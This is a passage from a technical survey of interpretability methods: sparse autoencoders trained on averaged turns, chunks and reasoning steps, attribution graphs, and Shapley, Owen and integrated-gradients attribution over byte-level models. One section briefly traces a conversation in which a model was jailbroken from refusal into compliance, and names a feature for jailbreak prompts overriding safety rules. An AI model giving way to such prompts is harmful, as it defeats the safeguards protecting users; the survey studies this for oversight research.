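$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2+\alpha\,\|\bar{x}-\hat{\bar{x}}_{\text{half}}\|^2$$

With $\alpha=1$, it does nearly as well as each specialised SAE on that SAE's own input. The decoupled version trains one SAE on the average and another on each token's difference from it. Der and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tracing causes, because a change that affects every token of a turn equally doesn't alter those differences, so the second SAE can't detect it.

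### Which features describe a turn better?

In one turn that Der and colleagues examine, a chatbot names 95 as the largest number under 100 without a 9 in it. (The right answer is 88.) The turn-averaged SAE activates a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token SAE only activates features about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged feature may respond to the puzzle rather than the error. The other examples they show for it are also wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle, which is what we would see in either case if chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong. An easy test would be to replace 95 with 88 and check whether the feature still activates.

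For a broader comparison, Der and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise 2,000 turns under 24 headings such as topic, tone, structure and certainty. They then compared the feature labels for each turn in four ways:

- A Claude model saw one list of labels and had to pick the right turn out of ten.
- It saw the summary and two lists of labels, and chose the list that described the turn more completely.
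- It ranked all five lists from best (1) to worst (5).
- A separate model measured how similar the labels were to the summary, with no judge involved.

They combined each per-token or nested feature's activations over the turn by taking either the sum or the highest value.

| Features | Right turn picked | Comparisons won | Average rank | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
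| Per-token, highest value | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, highest value | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

Per-token features are better for telling texts apart because they respond to distinctive details, while turn-averaged features describe a turn more fully.

The nested SAE makes the second result harder to interpret. About 99% of its top features came from the half trained on turn averages, yet the judge rated its lists less complete than the per-token ones. Its smaller number of turn-level features could be one reason, and the labels could be another. For the turn-averaged SAE, the labelling model received whole turns, each with one activation value, while for the other two SAEs it received individual highlighted tokens. The similarity test, where the nested SAE comes second, uses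 the same labels.

In a separate experiment, Der and colleagues compared poetic and plain answers from an earlier study to find features that were more active in the poetic ones. The top turn-averaged feature was "Assistant generating creative poems, verses, and rhyming content", and the top per-token feature was "Poetic content tokens in verse and rhyming compositions". These labels describe nearly the same property, but only the first sounds like a summary of a reply. Some labels were misleading. When the researchers told Qwen to make up facts, the top turn-averaged feature was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is almost the opposite of the instruction.

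The win rate also depends on the judge. With two Claude models as judges, each prompted in two ways, the turn-averaged features won 83.1%, 82.7%, 62.7% and 49.1% of comparisons. Der and colleagues discard the last set-up as unreliable, which seems fair for a result so close to chance. The other three still leave the size of the advantage uncertain.

The turn-averaged SAE also gave sensible results on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, roughly 150 times longer than its average training example. For a research paper about rendering grass, it activated features for computer graphics and academic writing, while the per-token list included no graphics features. However, Der and colleagues picked this paper and one other document by hand from about 50.

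### Attribution graphs with one set of nodes per turn

Long conversations are a particular problem for attribution graphs, which trace how features in earlier layers contribute to features in later layers and to the output. Each node is an active feature, and each edge estimates how much one feature affects another. A conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers with 128 features per position, has 128,000 possible nodes. Using one set of features per turn reduces this to 5,120. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, a shorter account by the same researchers, describes the intended use as investigating transcripts where a model behaves in a worrying way.

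The weight of the edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in the same or a later turn is

$$W_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t}a_{A,t}\,(d_A\cdot g_t)$$

The sum runs over the $n_A$ tokens of $A$'s turn, $a_{A,t}$ is how active $A$ is at token $t$, and $d_A$ is $A$'s direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much a small change to the activation at $t$ would change $B$'s average input. For turn-averaged features, $a_{A,t}$ is the same at every token.

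Der and colleagues first tested the graphs on a 12-paragraph system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot), using eight questions that each relate to one paragraph. In all eight cases, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral question. The increases were small, between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points, and nearly the same for all three kinds of SAE. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" raised the mathematics paragraph's share from 6.2% to 7.0% in the turn-averaged graph. Without the changes for the other paragraphs, we can't tell whether the relevant paragraph's share rose the most.

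The researchers also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. A program cut the graph from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000, and they picked out the main path by hand. It led back from a feature for repetitive text to one for "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules", and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. In the per-token version, the same search led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The turn-level account is much more plausible, but it comes from a single conversation, and its plausibility is not evidence that the edges are right.

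Der and colleagues tested the edge weights with 36,000 interventions. In each one, they added a feature's direction to every token in its turn and compared the effect on the target feature with the edge weight. The edge weight almost always had the same sign as the effect. Their sizes matched less well in longer conversations, and less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds. Two further measures estimate how much of the model's computation passes through the features rather than through reconstruction errors. The nested SAE scored highest on both and the turn-averaged SAE lowest. The turn-averaged graph is convenient to read but leaves out more of the computation, so the nested SAE looks like the better choice for attribution.

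### Chunks of ordinary text

Ordinary text has no turns, so *Beyond Token Scale* uses chunks of exactly 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, wherever the sentences happen to end. The model is Qwen3.5 9B, and each SAE has 65,536 features, an average budget of 128 and a billion tokens of training text. The study takes pairs of neighbouring chunks from the same document and runs the model on each chunk separately, so neither contains information from the other. It then averages the activations in each chunk and trains three kinds of SAE:

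- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it was given.
- Cross-Chunk gets one chunk's average and predicts the neighbour's.
- Joint-Chunk does both. It uses all its features to reconstruct its own chunk and half of them to predict the neighbour.

If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages and $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output, the main loss for Cross-Chunk is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\|\mu_B-\hat{y}(\mu_A)\|^2+\|\mu_A-\hat{y}(\mu_B)\|^2\Big)$$

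Two passages from one document usually share a subject but not their exact words, so this loss favours features that represent the subject. Comparing Mean-Chunk with the per-token SAEs shows the effect of a longer unit, and comparing Mean-Chunk with Cross-Chunk shows the effect of the training target. The per-token SAEs are a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, which encourages some features to persist between neighbouring tokens.

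In a random sample of 1,000 features from each SAE, a judge classed 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features as concepts rather than surface patterns, compared with 17.2% of the BatchTopK features. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, most Mean-Chunk features were not classed as concepts.

The retrieval test measures how well an SAE can match a chunk to another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks share very few words, so simple word matching is ineffective. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the per-token SAEs. This ability is useful, but it is close to what Cross-Chunk was trained to do.

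*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that between 45% and 90% of supposed reasoning features in per-token SAEs became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. A feature for backtracking, for instance, may only detect "wait". *Beyond Token Scale* therefore tests five kinds of reasoning in three sets of passages: the originals, versions rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove the cue words, and versions with the cue words but no reasoning. For each kind of reasoning, it selects one feature per SAE in advance. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the backtracking features of both per-token SAEs detected under 5%.

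The comparison is harder on the per-token SAEs than on the others. One set of passages contains reasoning but omits the cue words that the per-token features responded to, and the other contains those words but no reasoning. The study did not include a similar test built around the words that most strongly activate the chunk-level features. Its score averages the detection rate on the first set and the rejection rate on the second. BatchTopK scores 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, both below the 50% that a feature that never activated would score. The study justifies the design on the grounds that people searching for examples of reasoning will often need to find passages without obvious cue words. That is a good reason to run the test, but the 60-point gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary text. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning.

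Per-token SAEs also did well on some tests of how well the features group scientific papers by field. Silhouette measures how well separated the fields are overall, and neighbour purity is the share of a paper's closest neighbours that are in the same field. The last column is the accuracy of assigning newer papers to fields by their closest older neighbours.

| SAE | Silhouette | Neighbour purity | Accuracy on newer papers |
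|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.086 | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 0.102 | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 0.068 | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 0.100 | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk ranks last in every column, so a longer unit did not help by itself here. Cross-Chunk's lead must come largely from predicting the neighbour. That lead also varies by field, and the per-token SAEs had the purest neighbourhoods in economics and mathematics.

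### Steps of reasoning

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides worked solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks. Unlike the other methods, it reconstructs text instead of activations. The encoder is a small language model (Qwen2.5 0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B) that takes the earlier steps and the current one, and turns its final activation into a sparse vector. The decoder, a second language model, reconstructs the current step from the earlier steps and this vector. Since the decoder already has the earlier steps, the vector only needs to hold what the current step adds.

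There are as many features as numbers in the encoder's activation, 896 for Qwen and 2,048 for Llama. On average, 29% of the Qwen features and 16% of the Llama features are active, compared with 0.4% for the turn-averaged SAE. The Qwen features also became easier to describe as Yang and colleagues loosened the limit. Simple text patterns predicted their activity better, with F1 rising from 53% to 79% on school maths problems.

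They then trained probes to predict properties of a step. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on features from a per-token SAE, either taken from the step's last token or combined over the whole step by a small transformer. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

| What the probe reads | Is the step correct? (GSM8K) | Is the step correct? (MATH-500) | Does it follow logically? (MATH-500) | Error in predicted length (GSM8K) |
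|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best constant guess) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 tokens |
| Token features, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 tokens |
| Token features, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 tokens |
| Step features, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 tokens |
| Step features, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 tokens |

Step features predict length far better than token features, but this follows from the design, because the decoder could not write out a step without information about where it ends. The results for correctness and logic are more informative. Step features are better in two of the three columns, but token features are slightly better at recognising correct steps in MATH-500.

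Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before writing it. The probes can't establish this, because the encoder's input includes the complete step. The encoder was also trained further, so its features may not be ones the original model uses. The probes were still useful for weighting votes among 16 sampled answers to each question, raising Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% to 19.4%, though Qwen's rose only from 46.2% to 46.8%.

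To check that the vector holds only new information, they decoded it after the earlier steps of a different problem. Judges gave the output at least 4.9 out of 5 for not repeating the original context, but they had been instructed to give even nonsense a high score if it repeated nothing. The test therefore shows that little of the original context carries over, but not that the content of the step survives.

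In an earlier study, *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represented each step more simply, using the activation at the delimiter that ends it. They trained an ordinary SAE on these activations and found features for reflection, where a model checks its earlier work. Removing the average direction of these features at the end of every step made the model reflect less, and strengthening it made the model reflect more. One well-chosen position can thus be enough to represent a step. Der and colleagues acknowledge that models may concentrate information about a sentence at its full stop, and that averaging over the whole turn would dilute it.

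### Were the comparisons fair?

In the turn and chunk studies, the per-token SAE selects features at each token before the researchers combine them, which can hide a text's topic. Suppose the topic has the same moderate strength at every token, but 128 other features, different ones each time, are always stronger. An SAE limited to 128 features per token drops the topic everywhere, and taking a sum or maximum afterward can't recover it. If we average the activations first, the other features weaken and the topic may rank near the top. This is a drawback of per-token SAEs for describing long passages. A higher limit might fix it, but neither study tries one.

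*Beyond Token Scale* checks how much the scoring rule matters. Its reasoning test normally uses a feature's highest value at any token of a document, which gives per-token features many chances to activate by mistake. When the study instead averaged the token features within 128-token chunks first and reset the threshold, BatchTopK's backtracking feature rejected 24 points more of the passages that had only cue words, but it also missed 31 points more of the original passages. The Temporal SAE's results changed by no more than five points. The scoring rule can therefore change a per-token result substantially, in this case by reducing false alarms but increasing misses. The small transformer that Yang and colleagues trained to combine token features is a stronger remedy. It narrowed the gap on two of their three tests of correctness and logic but did not close it. On the third, token features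 were slightly ahead even without it.

Language models may also describe whole passages more easily than scattered tokens. One of the chunk study's tests adds to this problem by telling the labeller to treat 128 tokens as indivisible and not to look for a trigger word, which rules out the correct label for a feature that does respond to one word. The count of high-level features is a fairer test because the judge doesn't know which SAE a feature comes from and has to rule out a surface pattern before counting the feature as a concept. Mean-Chunk also did better than both per-token SAEs on retrieval, which needs no judge. Together these results make it likely that averaging produces more features for general subjects, though the tests on scientific papers show that this doesn't help with every task.

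None of the three studies shows that spans need natural boundaries. The chunk study got its results with arbitrary boundaries, which suggests that spans of this length don't need linguistic ones, but it did not train an SAE on whole sentences or paragraphs for comparison. The other two used only natural boundaries. *Think in Sentences* (2026) compares natural and arbitrary boundaries, though for a different purpose. It inserts extra markers into a model's input and finds that markers at the ends of sentences improve performance more than markers at regular intervals or random positions. Markers after every four or eight tokens make performance worse.

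A similar control for SAEs would keep the lengths of the units and change only their positions. *SOMBRERO* does this with H-Net's boundaries by sliding the whole pattern along the text. If we cut "the cats sat quietly" before each space and slide the cuts two characters to the right, we get "e c", "ats s", "at q" and "uietly", with "th" left over at the start. An SAE trained on the original units should have clearly more readable features than one trained on the shifted units. If it doesn't, the benefit comes from the lengths of the units rather than their positions.

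### What would carry over to patches?

The chunks in *Beyond Token Scale* average 198 tokens, or very roughly 800 bytes, while a patch in a byte-level model usually has four to eight bytes. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an SAE trained on patches would have more readable features than one trained on bytes. An average over a patch would still contain a lot of information about spelling, because a single word has too few letters for their effects to cancel out much.

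The reconstruction results are more relevant. If an SAE trained on tokens reconstructs averages of those tokens poorly, an SAE trained on byte vectors may not work on averages over a patch. The nested design could help, since one dictionary can learn to handle both individual vectors and their averages. It requires vectors of the same width, so in BLT it could combine byte vectors with their averages, or patch vectors with theirs, but not byte vectors with patch vectors.

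Turn averages would also work in a byte-level chat model, because the chat format marks where turns begin and end. But the average depends on how the model divides the turn. In the earlier BLT example, "quietly" is one of four patches at the higher threshold and one of six at the lower one, so its share of a plain average falls from 25% to 17%. Weighting each patch by its length gives the word 35% in both cases. A plain average generally gives extra weight to text that is hard to predict, because BLT divides that text into more patches. The researcher may want this weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

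The chunk study's method also needs adjusting because it runs the model on each chunk separately, and BLT's boundaries depend on the preceding text. A phrase that BLT would put in one long patch the second time it appears in a document might be split into several short patches if that second appearance starts a new chunk. Placing the boundaries once for the whole document and reusing them for each chunk would avoid this, although they would then reflect text that the chunk doesn't contain.

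Researchers could use Bolmo to test directly how much the patches matter for long spans. They could train one turn-averaged SAE on Bolmo's patch vectors and another on the token vectors of the original Olmo model, using the same conversations. Bolmo's ordinary patch boundaries are almost the same as Olmo's token boundaries, so they should also train a third SAE on a version of Bolmo with longer patches. If all three SAEs find similar features, the choice of smaller unit matters little once the vectors are averaged over a turn.

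## How should attribution divide credit among units that vary and move?

Attribution usually divides a fixed total, the difference between a model's output on a text and its output on a neutral version of that text. Splitting one word into more pieces may therefore take credit from its neighbour. How much credit the neighbour loses depends on whether the method removes units or follows gradients. An SAE, by contrast, can describe one word with more features without taking any away from the next. Model-chosen units add another problem, because their boundaries can move while the researcher is testing them.

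### Removing units: the Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In attribution, the players are units of text. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the units in the set $S$ are present and a neutral replacement stands in for the others. With $n$ units in the full set $N$, unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

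This is the average change in output when unit $i$ joins, over every order in which the units could join. The scores always add up to the total difference in output.

Suppose a model reading "not good" outputs 1, meaning a negative review, only if "n", "o", "t" and "good" are all present, and 0 otherwise. When the units are added one at a time, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. If the three letters are separate players, each of the four players is last in 6 of the 24 orders and receives 1/4, so the letters of "not" receive 3/4 in total. If "not" is a single player, it receives 1/2.

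| Players | Total for "not" | Total for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "n", "o", "t", "good" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| "n", "ot", "good" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "not", "good" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All seven letters | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. BLT could plausibly produce the second row at a low threshold and the third at a higher one, since the first letter of a word often gets its own patch.

The scores change because the Shapley value divides the effect of a combination equally among the units that the combination needs. Splitting a word doesn't change its total if all of those units are in that word, but if the combination spans two words, as negation does, the word with more pieces gets more of the credit.

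Adding up the pieces afterwards doesn't undo this. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the Shapley scores of a word's tokens to score the word, and notes that this keeps the scores additive. The total is preserved, but the sum for "not" would be 3/4 instead of the 1/2 it would get as a single player. *TokenShapley* (2025) sums in two directions, over the tokens of a response and over the tokens of a sentence in the source text. The first sum is exact, because the Shapley value for a sum of outputs is the sum of the Shapley values for each output. The second is a convention, and it generally differs from the score the sentence would get as one unit.

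The difference may be small in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole examples in a prompt in three ways: by adding their token scores, by taking the highest token score, and by treating each example as a single unit. The overall trends were similar, except for one gradient method on one task. But examples in a prompt tend to have similar lengths, so their scores have less room to differ across the three approaches than scores for words and patches would.

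### Keeping a word together: the Owen value

Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to players who belong to groups. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), his version averages over only the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. If "n", "o" and "t" form a group, 12 of the 24 orders qualify. "Good" is last in six of them and still receives 1/2, while each letter is last in two and receives 1/6.

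As a formula, for a unit in a group of $g$ members when there are $m$ groups,

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{T}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\big(v(H\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(H\cup T)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a subset of the other groups, each included whole, and $T$ is a subset of the other members of the unit's own group. For "n", the only nonzero term is the one where $H$ contains the group "good" and $T$ contains "o" and "t". Its weight is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

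A group's total always equals the Shapley value it would have as a single player, so a researcher can divide a word's credit among its parts without changing the word's total. The restriction also reduces the number of terms to compute. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the method to images, gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one, where player 1's value has eight terms, compared with 32 for the ordinary Shapley value.

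The saving matters more for bytes. "The cats sat quietly" has 20 bytes, which can be present or absent in more than a million combinations. Grouping the bytes into four words, each with its preceding space, reduces this to 2,448. *The Query Channel* (2026) makes the related point that finer segmentation enlarges the set of combinations a method has to explore, so a fixed number of model runs may be too few to recover reliable scores.

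The Owen value still depends on the groups. If we used two patches, "no" and "t good", as groups in the first example, each would receive 1/2. The letters "n", "o" and "t" and the word "good" would then get 1/4 each, so "not" would again get 3/4. A researcher asking about words should therefore group by words, even if the model's patches cross them. *SCAR* (2025) uses Owen values to spread a reward over the text that a language model generates, and treats segmentation as a setting that trades detail against computation. Groups can also be nested, with letters inside words and words inside sentences. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) applies this nested version, sometimes called the Owen-Winter value, to long documents.

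### Following gradients: byte scores that add up

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid removing units one by one. Their method, integrated gradients, moves the whole input gradually from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

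$F$ is the model's output and $x_i$ is one number in the input. For text, the input consists of the vectors for the tokens or bytes, and the baseline is often a set of zero vectors. A byte's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vector.

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, and the score for any span is exactly the sum of the scores within it. The input values all move together along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, which stays the same whether the researcher later groups the bytes into words, patches or sentences. For a fixed baseline and path, one calculation therefore works for every choice of unit, whereas Shapley values must be recalculated whenever the players change.

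However, exact addition doesn't make the method indifferent to length. We can write a smooth version of the earlier example as $F=n\cdot o\cdot t\cdot g$, where each variable rises from 0 to 1 and $g$ stands for "good". On the straight line every variable equals $\alpha$, so every derivative is $\alpha^3$ and every score is

$$\int_0^1\alpha^3\,d\alpha=\frac14$$

The scores for the letters of "not" add up to 3/4 however they are grouped, but the word would score 1/2 in a model that received it as a single input, with $F=w\cdot g$. Integrated gradients thus removes the dependence on the researcher's grouping, but its scores still depend on the pieces that the model takes in. Word scores could differ between Bolmo and the tokenized model it came from for this reason alone.

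The two approaches can also divide credit differently when the units are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input that equals 1, which is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer is better. Their practical argument for integrated gradients is that it usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many inputs there are.

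A byte's score is harder to interpret in BLT because Pagnoni and colleagues add lookup entries to each byte's vector, covering stretches of up to eight bytes. "Not good" is exactly eight bytes long, so the vector at the final "d" includes an entry for the whole phrase. If the path starts from zero vectors, the "d" gets any credit that this entry earns. If the path changes only the plain byte vectors, the baseline is meant to be neutral but still contains the phrase. A researcher can avoid both problems by also starting the lookup entries from zero and scoring a span long enough to contain the whole phrase.

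### Should long units get a sum or an average?

Once each byte has a score, the researcher has to combine the scores within each unit. Suppose every byte of "not" scores 0.07 and every byte of "quietly" scores 0.04. Summing the scores ranks "quietly" first, at 0.28 to 0.21, while averaging them ranks "not" first, at 0.07 to 0.04.

A unit's summed credit measures how much of the output difference the whole unit accounts for, and only sums add up to the total difference. The average is more useful for finding the shortest passage worth reading because it measures how concentrated the credit is, but it also depends on how the script uses bytes. Most Tamil characters take three bytes, so a Tamil word's average per byte is about a third of its average per character. Reporting the sum with the unit's length lets readers work out either ranking.

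The attribution method itself may produce part of a ranking. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the highest-scoring tokens should have been spread evenly over positions and symbols. In one test with full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence, and integrated gradients favoured full stops. A patch in a byte-level model could similarly rank high because the method favours its position or the bytes it contains.

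Longer units hide some of the differences between attribution methods. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Two methods may pick different words in the same phrase, and so agree on the span but not on the token. But a sentence has fewer spans than tokens, so some of the increase would probably occur by chance.

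### What if the boundaries move during the test?

With an ordinary tokenizer, changing a letter can change the tokens of that word but usually leaves the next word's tokens unchanged. In BLT, a small entropy model predicts each byte from a 512-byte window of earlier text, so an edit can move boundaries several sentences after it. Boundaries before the edit stay the same because BLT places them without looking ahead. Clearing the context at every new line, as Pagnoni and colleagues did for their largest run, confines the effect to one line.

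Suppose BLT divides "the cats sat quietly" into four patches, and a researcher replaces "sat" with "lay" to measure the influence of "sat". If this makes the "q" slightly easier to predict, its entropy may drop below the threshold, and "lay quietly" would become one patch. The replacement would then also remove the patch boundary before "quietly", so an attribution method that treats patches as players would have one fewer player.

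We can separate the two effects. Let $F(x,B)$ be the output for text $x$ with boundaries $B$, and let $B(x)$ be the boundaries that the model chooses for $x$. If $x'$ is the edited text, then

$$F(x,B(x))-F(x',B(x'))=\underbrace{F(x,B(x))-F(x',B(x))}_{\text{changed text, old boundaries}}+\underbrace{F(x',B(x))-F(x',B(x'))}_{\text{moved boundaries}}$$

In an invented example, the output is 0.80 for the original text, 0.60 for the edited text with the old boundaries, and 0.45 for the edited text with its own boundaries. The edit lowers the output by 0.35. Changing the text first attributes 0.20 of that drop to the text and 0.15 to the boundaries, but the split depends on the order. If the original text with the new boundaries gives 0.70, changing the boundaries first attributes only 0.10 to the boundaries and 0.25 to the text. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.225 for the text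 and 0.125 for the boundaries.

Recomputing the boundaries shows what the model would have done with the other text, so it is the right test for questions about behaviour, such as whether a customer's name affected a decision. Holding the boundaries fixed shows how the model uses the content of those bytes under a given division of the text, which is usually the question in studies of internal mechanisms, but the model may have to process patches it would never form itself. The boundary effect can be large, since Vera Zúñiga measured changes in BLT's loss from adding or removing patch starts alone.

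Holding boundaries fixed is easy when the replacement has the same number of bytes, as "lay" and "sat" do. After a deletion, the researcher has to decide whether an emptied patch disappears or stays as a blank position. In H-Net, the researcher also has to hold the boundary probabilities constant, because the model uses them to blend the outputs of neighbouring patches. Assigning credit to single bytes is risky in scripts where a character takes several bytes, because replacing one byte can produce invalid text.

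For behavioural questions, the simplest approach is to define the players as spans of the original text, such as words, and let the model divide each altered version into patches as it normally would. The Shapley scores still add up to the total difference, and each score still belongs to a span of text that the reader can see.

Gradients don't offer the same choice in BLT, because no gradient passes from the main model's output back through the entropy threshold. The vectors between the baseline and the input also don't correspond to any bytes, so new boundaries can't be computed from them. Integrated gradients on BLT therefore holds the boundaries fixed, and its scores omit any influence a byte has by moving a boundary.

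H-Net is harder to handle because its boundaries depend on the encoder's vectors, so patches can appear or vanish along the path. Hwang and colleagues' smoothing lets gradients reach the boundary probabilities, but the decision at the 0.5 threshold is still abrupt. The proof of completeness requires an output without jumps. If the total difference is 0.8 and the output jumps by 0.3 when a patch appears, the scores will add up to 0.5. H-Net's training also uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if a rounded number had not been rounded, so the software may not return the true gradients.

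Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the output difference, and adding steps if they don't. In H-Net, a gap that remains after many more steps is a sign of moving boundaries or substitute gradients. A reasonable response would be to freeze the boundaries and their probabilities throughout the calculation.

### Tools that let people choose the units

Several tools already separate the unit of attribution from the model's own units, though they were designed for models with tokenizers. Captum, a general library for explaining neural networks, added this option for language models in 2023 (Miglani et al.). It also lets users choose what replaces each part of a prompt. For example, they can replace "Dave" with "Sarah" or with a random draw from a list of common names, which keeps the altered prompt natural.

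The parts can be large, such as whole examples in a prompt. In one demonstration, Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to classify a fifth, favourable one. When they treated each example as a player, all four Shapley values for the answer "Positive" were negative, from −0.04 to −0.28. The examples had made the model less confident in the right answer, which would be hard to notice in a long list of token scores.

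MExGen, the framework in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), adjusts its units as it runs, first scoring whole sentences and then dividing only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. A grammatical parser finds the phrases, which have at most ten words. One version of the method, C-LIME, removes up to three units at a time and fits a linear model to the results. It uses ten altered texts per unit, so the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units instead of exponentially.

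To compare explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text first and measured how quickly the output changed. Removing a long unit removes more text, which gives it an unfair advantage, so they divided each unit's score by its number of tokens before ranking. Over the first 20% of tokens, C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, a standard method that groups tokens automatically, in all five combinations of model and dataset. For a small news summariser, the area under the curve was 14.7 for C-LIME and 10.7 for PartitionSHAP. The gap was smaller for question answering, at 61.2 against 59.4.

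The scoring algorithms also differ, so these results don't show that linguistic units are better. In one case, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave Captum's version of LIME the same units as their own methods, and it still did worse, so the algorithm evidently matters. They also asked 88 machine learning practitioners whether they preferred explanations by sentence or at several levels. The split was 43.8% to 56.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

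*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the units, starting from words, sentences or paragraphs and then marking any phrase as a unit. In its example, a model advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Sentence-level scores identified the two relevant sentences. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" and found that the model had relied on them. The fidelity score, which comes from a similar removal test, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The test's horizontal axis counts words rather than units, again to avoid favouring large groups.

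Ten people, six of them with machine learning experience, used CafGa to make explanations. Four experts then chose the most helpful explanation from among these and automatic ones. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The advantage was largest on questions that require combining several facts, where people can mark each fact as a unit. The study is small, as Boyle and colleagues acknowledge. It also measured helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a person who divides a text according to the reasoning they expect will tend to get an explanation that looks reasonable even if it is inaccurate.

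A free choice of units can also hide how much an input matters. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and changed only how the explanation represented a person's age. Grouping ages into ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance in one person's explanation, and by as many as 20 places in some other cases. They used tables of personal data, not text, but a company could similarly choose the segmentation in which an awkward word scores lowest. Fixing the units before seeing any scores would prevent this. When that isn't practical, the researcher can report the scores under at least one other segmentation.

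### How can one circuit cover spans of different lengths?

The methods so far explain one text at a time. Researchers also want to know which parts of a model perform a task across many texts, and there the varying units have to be matched with one another. A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, start from a method that scores each connection, or edge, by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a different prompt:

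$$g(e)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\nabla_v M$$

Edge $e$ runs from component $u$ to component $v$. The vectors $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are $u$'s outputs on the original and altered prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the chosen performance measure $M$ with respect to $v$'s input.

Automatic methods usually add these scores over all positions in the text. This can go wrong in two ways. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5, although it matters a lot at both. An edge that scores 10 at each of 12 positions gets 120 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single crucial position. In a test on GPT-2 by Haklay and colleagues, removing either problem changed about 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, while using a different sample of the data changed about 4%.

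They therefore score each edge separately at each position, including the attention edges that connect two positions. This is simple when every prompt has the same structure, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. But replacing "war" with "Black Plague" adds tokens and shifts every later position.

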